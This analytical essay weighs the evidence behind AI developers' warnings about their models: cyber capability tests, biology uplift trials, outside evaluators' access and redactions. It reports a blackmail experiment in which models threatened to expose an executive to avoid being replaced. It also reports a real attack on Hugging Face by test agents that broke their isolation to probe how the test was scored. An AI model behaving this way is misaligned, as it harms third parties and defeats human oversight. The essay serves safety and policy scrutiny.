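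Mozilla's engineers recalled in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that, a few months earlier, open-source maintainers had known AI bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop". Anyone could generate a plausible report in moments, and a maintainer then had to spend hours finding out that it was wrong. After that experience, Mozilla is unlikely to have shipped 271 fixes for bugs that didn't exist. The comparison with 22 is weaker evidence, because the Firefox team had also had two more months to improve its methods. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen.

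Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to the model, starting with eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. All these companies are unlikely to have agreed to invent faults in their own products. But outsiders mostly saw totals, because publishing the details would have put users at risk, and the partners had some reason to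 speak well of a supplier that gave them something their competitors couldn't buy.

Anthropic published more detailed figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It had scanned over 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic checked 1,752 of the serious ones, except for a small number that Anthropic checked itself. They judged 90.6% to be real, and 62.4% to be both real and as severe as the model had rated them. These percentages matter more than the headline total because they show how often the model was wrong.

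Repairs came more slowly. On 22 May, according to a copy of Anthropic's disclosure dashboard preserved by the security site Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, or about 6%. By 2 November, the dashboard showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can now look up many of the resulting security advisories, which cover programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. The November figures are imperfect evidence about Mythos Preview because they include flaws found by other Claude models, and because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first.

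### AISI's own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulation AISI had built of a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

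AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on the first simulation could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because the earlier version and every other model had failed to finish that simulation.

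OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test that neither company had designed. The result supports Anthropic's warning that other companies would soon have models like its own, though it also makes Anthropic's product look less exceptional.

AISI had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

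### The sceptics and the later evidence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded almost at once with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had tested the model under easier conditions than an attacker would face, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified set-up, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that "we were played", but accepted the demonstration as a proof of concept and a reason to get regulation in order.

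His point about easy conditions held up well at first, since AISI's simulations had the same weakness. The attack on Hugging Face three months later undercut his point. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI models, so the attack isn't evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, but the target was a working company whose staff noticed the intrusion and responded.

The point about other models depends heavily on the "simplified set-up". A model can find a flaw much more easily when it is shown the stretch of code that contains it than when it is given a whole program and asked whether anything is wrong. A fair comparison would also count how often the weaker model reports flaws in sound code.

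Whether Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance depends on the measure. The blogger Zvi reported in *Claude Mythos #3* on an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam using a broad index of AI capabilities. Naam found that the model was above Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and was now slightly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the analysis was meaningful. For cyber tasks, AISI had estimated in February that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, though AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Even a model that is on trend can be dangerous if the trend has reached the point where attacks become practical.

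Marcus returned to the subject in May, when people on social media panicked over a graph by METR. The graph estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mythos Preview had reached about sixteen hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that the graph covers only software work, and that exponential growth rarely continues for long. He compared the extrapolations to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until he leaves for college.

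AISI's results weaken the first objection, at least for hacking. AISI used an 80% success rate, and Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text the model could process. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them. The results also don't answer the objection about breadth. Marcus predicted that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how many paid online jobs an AI system can do. Finding thousands of software flaws is little evidence for or against that prediction.

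Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool used by a huge number of devices, had more direct evidence. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, and his team confirmed one. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", though he noted that he could speak only for one code base. A community effort then found 18 more flaws that the model had missed, including one that was 25 years old (SecurityWeek, *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*).

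In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say which model it had used. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the team accepted five of them, or 11%. Another 36 were real bugs that curl's maintainers did not consider security problems, so 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified something wrong with the code. Anthropic's dashboard gives 94.2% of reviewed findings as valid, but that figure also includes real flaws that a maintainer will probably never fix because they pose little practical threat. It is therefore more comparable to curl's 91% than to its 11%. The model usually finds real flaws but often misjudges how much they matter, as Stenberg also concluded about the scanner's reports.

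Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found the same pattern across many projects. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared the severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. He also found that Anthropic's public records were inconsistent, with the dashboard counting 421 patched flaws when the detailed ledger listed 202. Readers should probably discount Anthropic's original claim of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" by about a third to a half, which still leaves thousands.

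In April the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called Mozilla's total "an extraordinary number". He was more critical after the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and said there was "something fishy" about data that showed so few patches. He objected above all to Anthropic withholding the details and asking for trust. The published advisories have since addressed part of that complaint. AISI's first comparison is also evidence against his claim that other models were just as good, although it tested a different skill. More people can now test the models themselves, because in October Anthropic widened a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to its most capable models, including a successor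 called Mythos 5.1.

Outsiders have therefore confirmed that by spring 2026 an AI model could find serious flaws in large numbers and carry out a long attack on a weak network. People can fully agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether anyone should slow down. Dario Amodei went well beyond these findings in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he wrote that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are tools of global and national strategic consequence, and argued for mandatory testing. Mozilla concluded from its own 271 flaws that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

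### Biology

Mythos Preview was a favourable case because the evidence could be made harmless. Publishing the details of a software flaw does little damage once a maintainer has repaired it and users have updated. A working method for making a dangerous pathogen has no equivalent of a patch, so a developer that demonstrated the method openly would be giving others the means to make the pathogen.

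Researchers can instead measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted a set of safe laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved.

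This result should lower confidence in claims that the models of 2025 could turn a beginner into a bioweapons maker. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

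The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced several times. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Outsiders can't check that claim against the trial result, because the trial tested different models with novices, and nobody can recruit a representative sample of well-funded weapons programmes. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and a trial that takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse will always describe models that are no longer the best.

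Amodei has written that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones. His warning is somewhat more credible because Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview's cyber capability and others then confirmed it. But Anthropic's staff could still be wrong about biology. In hacking they can watch a program fail, while in biology they have to infer what a real attacker would do from tests that stop well short of an attack.

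Developers can withhold evidence to protect trade secrets just as thoroughly as they do for safety reasons. When Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview's jump in ability meant that AI was already accelerating AI research, its most direct evidence concerned a particular research advance. In a passage that Zvi quotes, the company called this the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It shared more details with external reviewers, but everyone else had to rely on the company's account.

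### Misbehaviour in invented scenarios

When the danger comes from a model's own conduct, a developer can usually publish the demonstration safely, but people may not accept it as evidence of danger.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers by having them handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of this scenario.

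Critics replied that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had invented a threat, left a compromising secret in plain view and removed most other ways to avoid the threat. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might just be continuing the story in the obvious direction. Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made a broader version of this complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, ran too few controls and read human intentions into what they saw.

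Anthropic's researchers had already conceded much of this, saying that their scenarios were artificial and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They defended the work as a stress test, which can be informative even if its conditions are rare in practice. They also ran controls with neither a threat to the model nor a conflict between its goals and the company's. The blackmail almost disappeared, so the models were responding to something specific in the situation.

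The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This is some evidence that the model was not just playing along with a fiction, because a model doing that should not behave worse when it thinks the situation is real. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be a reliable guide to what drives its behaviour.

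Anthropic published its code, so sceptics can rerun the experiment, change the story and see whether the effect survives. This makes it a more repeatable demonstration than most of what is known about Mythos Preview. Nobody has to suspect hidden staging either, because the published materials include it. The experiment shows that models from several companies will do this under some conditions, but not how often those conditions arise when a model is handling someone's actual email.

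### The Hugging Face attack

Critics cannot fairly call an incident contrived, because nobody designed it to make a point. The attack on Hugging Face of 11–13 July 2026 was persuasive partly because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it. Hugging Face therefore could not have shaped its account to support an AI company's warning. OpenAI's admission also exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and lost business. A company might exaggerate how clever its model is, but it would have little reason to confess falsely to breaking into another firm.

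On 26 August the evaluator METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published reports alongside OpenAI's own. METR found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had been exchanging messages. METR also thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

METR and Redwood gave outsiders a second opinion on OpenAI's records, but those records were still the main source of information about why the agents acted as they did. A sceptic who doubts that explanation still has no good reason to doubt that the attack happened, because Hugging Face could confirm it.

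The incident also gives Anthropic's researchers a better, though incomplete, answer to the complaint about invented scenarios, because the models did serious harm to a real company that nobody had asked them to do. But the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, so their task already involved attacking something, and an assistant doing ordinary office work might never behave like this.

Incidents can make warnings believable, but only after the danger has become real. Even this attack took about a week to trace, and an independently examined account took six weeks to reach the public. The damage was limited and Hugging Face recovered. If a company or country couldn't recover from the danger, waiting for an incident would mean waiting too long. The absence of incidents so far is only weak evidence that the next model is safe.

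## Outside evaluators inside the company

An incident persuades people only after harm has occurred. An outside evaluator can examine a developer's private evidence before then and say whether it supports the warning. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models, often shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that such tests miss too much. A developer may use a dangerous model inside the company long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Apollo noted that the Hugging Face attack arose at a much earlier stage of development than these tests cover. Apollo was itself preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

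External tests can't settle some claims. Dario Amodei's main reason for calling for a slowdown was that AI was speeding up AI research inside the companies, and nobody can check that by testing a released model. An evaluator needs the company's records, and the company sets the terms for sharing them.

### How the terms change the weight of a verdict

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts question how independent reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI are, because the companies choose their own evaluators. A developer can gain from this choice even if every evaluator is honest. In the worked example, an independent evaluator confirmed a true warning 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, which raised the official's belief from 17% to 62%. If the developer instead engages three such evaluators and publicises only a verdict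 that agrees with it, at least one will confirm a true warning 99% of the time and a false one 27% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to less than 4, and the official's belief should rise only to about 42%, but the official can make that correction only by knowing that there were three evaluators.

Payment can bias an evaluator too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. An organisation that evaluates frontier models can't do much without access to them, so the threat of losing access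 could influence METR much as the threat of losing a fee would.

An evaluator's verdict also covers only what the evaluator has seen. In the worked example, a confirmation was worth a ratio of only 2 when the company selected the data. In most real arrangements, the company controls only part of the selection. The evaluator requests the records on a list, and the company supplies most of them and refuses a few. Readers then need to know who wrote the list and what the company refused.

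Interviews help an evaluator find out about records it didn't know to ask for. They work less well if the company picks the interviewees, because it may leave out employees who dispute its account. Private interviews are better than supervised ones because employees may be less willing to dispute that account when supervised.

The company may also be able to remove passages from the public version of the evaluator's report. Readers then have less to check, though the evaluator's own grounds for its conclusion are no weaker. The cuts do less harm if the evaluator can publish its conclusion unaltered and say which findings depend on the missing passages. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a cut was harmless or removed the main reason for doubt.

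If a developer uses a single evaluator and can veto publication of its report, a published confirmation is as persuasive as it would be without the veto, because the veto doesn't make the evaluator easier to convince. But the developer can keep outsiders from seeing a report that contradicts it. Outsiders can still draw conclusions from the missing report if they know the evaluation took place. Otherwise they learn nothing, which is the same problem as in Dye's model, where managers may or may not have information to disclose.

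### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the most detailed public test of these terms so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to METR's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute (the processing power used to train models), records of efficiency improvements, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The two sides had agreed in advance on a wide range of topics, which excluded particularly sensitive matters. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information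 that it considered too sensitive.

METR based its central figure on an index of AI capability. The research organisation Epoch AI builds the index by combining scores from many benchmarks, and Anthropic maintains its own version. METR estimated that Anthropic's models climbed the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects the statistical uncertainty in the index results. METR's wider range presumably also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress.

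The unreleased models change the result considerably. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three recent ones, whose training finished between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. An outsider could therefore have analysed all the public data competently and still missed the acceleration.

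METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It estimated that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused are both uncertain, and these uncertainties compound. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for half of the increase, AI has made progress about 15% faster. If progress is 3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made it 160% faster. Neither case is far outside what METR considered plausible, but a government might reasonably ignore the first and treat the second as an emergency.

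Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for a whole company. Staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

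METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident that it had understood them correctly.

METR listed reasons why it might have overestimated the speed-up. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress on those may be faster than on messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. Ramez Naam had made a related point about Mythos Preview, arguing that Anthropic had been catching up with OpenAI. To the extent that he is right, the doubling is better evidence about Anthropic than about the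 industry. But METR might instead have underestimated the speed-up if further automation of research is already adding to it.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, describe its access and say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It reported that some of its most important findings did.

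According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the report did not make the evidence transparent and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Readers of the public version can still use the index scores to partly check that progress sped up. They have far less evidence about why it sped up or whether it will continue, and those questions matter more to anyone deciding on a slowdown.

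Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

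It is hard for outsiders to tell how much each of McCandlish's two reasons mattered. A research method that doubles a company's pace is a valuable trade secret, and publishing it also helps rivals go faster, so Anthropic would have wanted to remove the same passages whether it cared about safety, profit or both. METR's right to disclose the effect of the redactions is more useful to readers than any statement about the motive for them.

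thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. This may be true, since METR called that evidence the most informative. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it, so the missing pages probably don't contain a single fact that would settle the matter. thezvi also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

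METR's earlier reviews depended less on secrets. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). METR read the unredacted version and also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the public one. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The speed of AI research may be harder to report on openly, because the evidence about it largely describes how the company does its work.

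### Risk reports that leaned towards reassurance

METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and a private version of it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This is evidence against the theory that Anthropic habitually exaggerates danger. A company that exaggerated at every opportunity would be unlikely to understate the trend that its chief executive cited a few weeks later as his main reason for slowing down. The finding gives some support to the view that Anthropic's sales motive outweighs its wish to alarm people. If that view is right, its warnings deserve more weight.

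But the August report and Amodei's September essay had different purposes. A developer is tempted to understate danger in a risk report, which helps justify what it is already doing, and to overstate it in an essay calling for industry-wide limits. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that from her reading of its report, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, Anthropic had a reason to avoid describing the acceleration plainly. A more innocent explanation is that some models in METR's analysis had not finished training when Anthropic wrote the August report.

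Comparing METR's findings with Amodei's claims is a better test of whether he exaggerated. METR's best estimate supports his claim that progress has become faster, and probably his claim that AI's help with research is the main cause. He described progress as drastically faster, which is fair for a doubling but generous for a 30% increase, which METR could not rule out. METR's estimate does not confirm his forecast of a destructive botnet.

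The August finding was also METR's second criticism in a year of an Anthropic risk report for being too reassuring about automated research. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

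Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. When it summarised the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the logic of the argument, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the danger, before automating it completely. METR reported a speed-up of this kind six months later.

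METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, because it had its own test results and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field in the months since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. If an evaluator reports only whether it agrees with a claim, people judging a warning can't tell when a true claim has a poor argument behind it.

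Anthropic planned to revise the report after METR's comments. METR published one review of the original text and another that took account of the expected changes, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Without that review, the public might have seen only a corrected report and a favorable verdict. But METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the company had not published, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

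After the November assessment, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. In July, outside experts could read OpenAI's framework but lacked the facts to apply it to the Hugging Face attack. Because METR had seen the relevant facts in November, Cotra could make a specific claim about a threshold, and Anthropic now has to agree with it or explain why it is wrong.

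### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The November assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator programme that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic had arranged it earlier in the year, on weaker terms. Anthropic announced the embedded programme on 15 October, saying that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

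The talks before the announcement had been difficult. According to a report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. METR also wanted evaluators of unreleased models to have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

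Anthropic agreed to much of this. It can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices, and it can require redactions only within narrow limits. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could remove any non-public information.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, although outsiders have especially little evidence of their own in biology. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access later.

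Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access was nothing like an employee's. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

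The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
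| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing anything it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI against careless remarks and gossip, but it also means that an employee who tells Apollo about a problem achieves little unless a document proves it or the company admits it.

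METR's first project at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run. The run is OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged that the project was narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider study of OpenAI's monitoring systems but have yet to settle its scope. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that thezvi thought looked like contract work.

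None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the structure made it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. They may hold a grudge, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know how OpenAI deals with outside reviewers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that when he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

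OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase and said they met its commitments under the White House accord, the voluntary agreement on outside auditing that six companies signed in September. They may well do so, since the accord required less than Altman had promised. Even so, METR could plausibly discover something at Anthropic that nobody had asked it to look for, while its agreed scope at OpenAI makes that much less likely there.

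Both companies fall short of some outside recommendations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating serious concerns. At OpenAI, Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's about six weeks.

### Why an independent evaluator could still be wrong

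An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it. METR's record is fairly reassuring. In May it said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave it employee-like access in October. In November METR reported that another Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration. But outsiders can't tell whether METR softened other criticisms or chose not to ask some questions. It's hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred in November. A finding of rapid acceleration supported Amodei's essay and might have appealed to investors ahead of the company's planned stock market listing, but it also led to headlines about Anthropic speeding up while asking everyone to slow down.

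Critics may worry more that METR shares Anthropic's outlook. METR exists because its founders and staff take the risks of advanced AI seriously, as do many people at Anthropic. If METR would make the same mistakes as Anthropic, its agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator with the developer's outlook would confirm half of all false warnings, while an independent one would confirm 10%. Confirmation from the evaluator with the developer's outlook would then raise the official's belief from 17% to only 24%.

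METR's expectations before the assessment are evidence against the simplest version of this objection. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who find more than they expected are less likely to have read their own fears into the data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves about the result.

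METR also depended on Anthropic in a subtler way. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably improved the report, but any blind spots they had could also have affected METR's conclusions. After an earlier review of Anthropic, METR had warned that its methods would not stand up to a developer trying to game them. The team would have benefited from an evaluator with Naam's doubts about the trend, since a sceptic's agreement would have been harder to attribute to a shared outlook.

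The small number of evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of examined procedures. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. METR needed about 11 weeks to answer a few related questions about the pace of one company's research, which suggests that he has a point. METR also has a leading role at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect what the public believes about both.

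The evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation were short of time. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They said the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this as a reason to consider the study incomplete. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the admissions come from the investigators, and they make the study's explanation of the motives of the agents under investigation less certain.

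More staff and more time would not remove every source of error. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay written before METR finished its assessment, that it was too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor checks a claim against a settled standard, but companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough to check, and researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. In a field this young, two competent evaluators could read the same evidence and reach different conclusions, so Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public. Her own organisation had to publish its conclusions in November without most of the evidence behind them.

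## Keeping dangerous details secret while proving the claim

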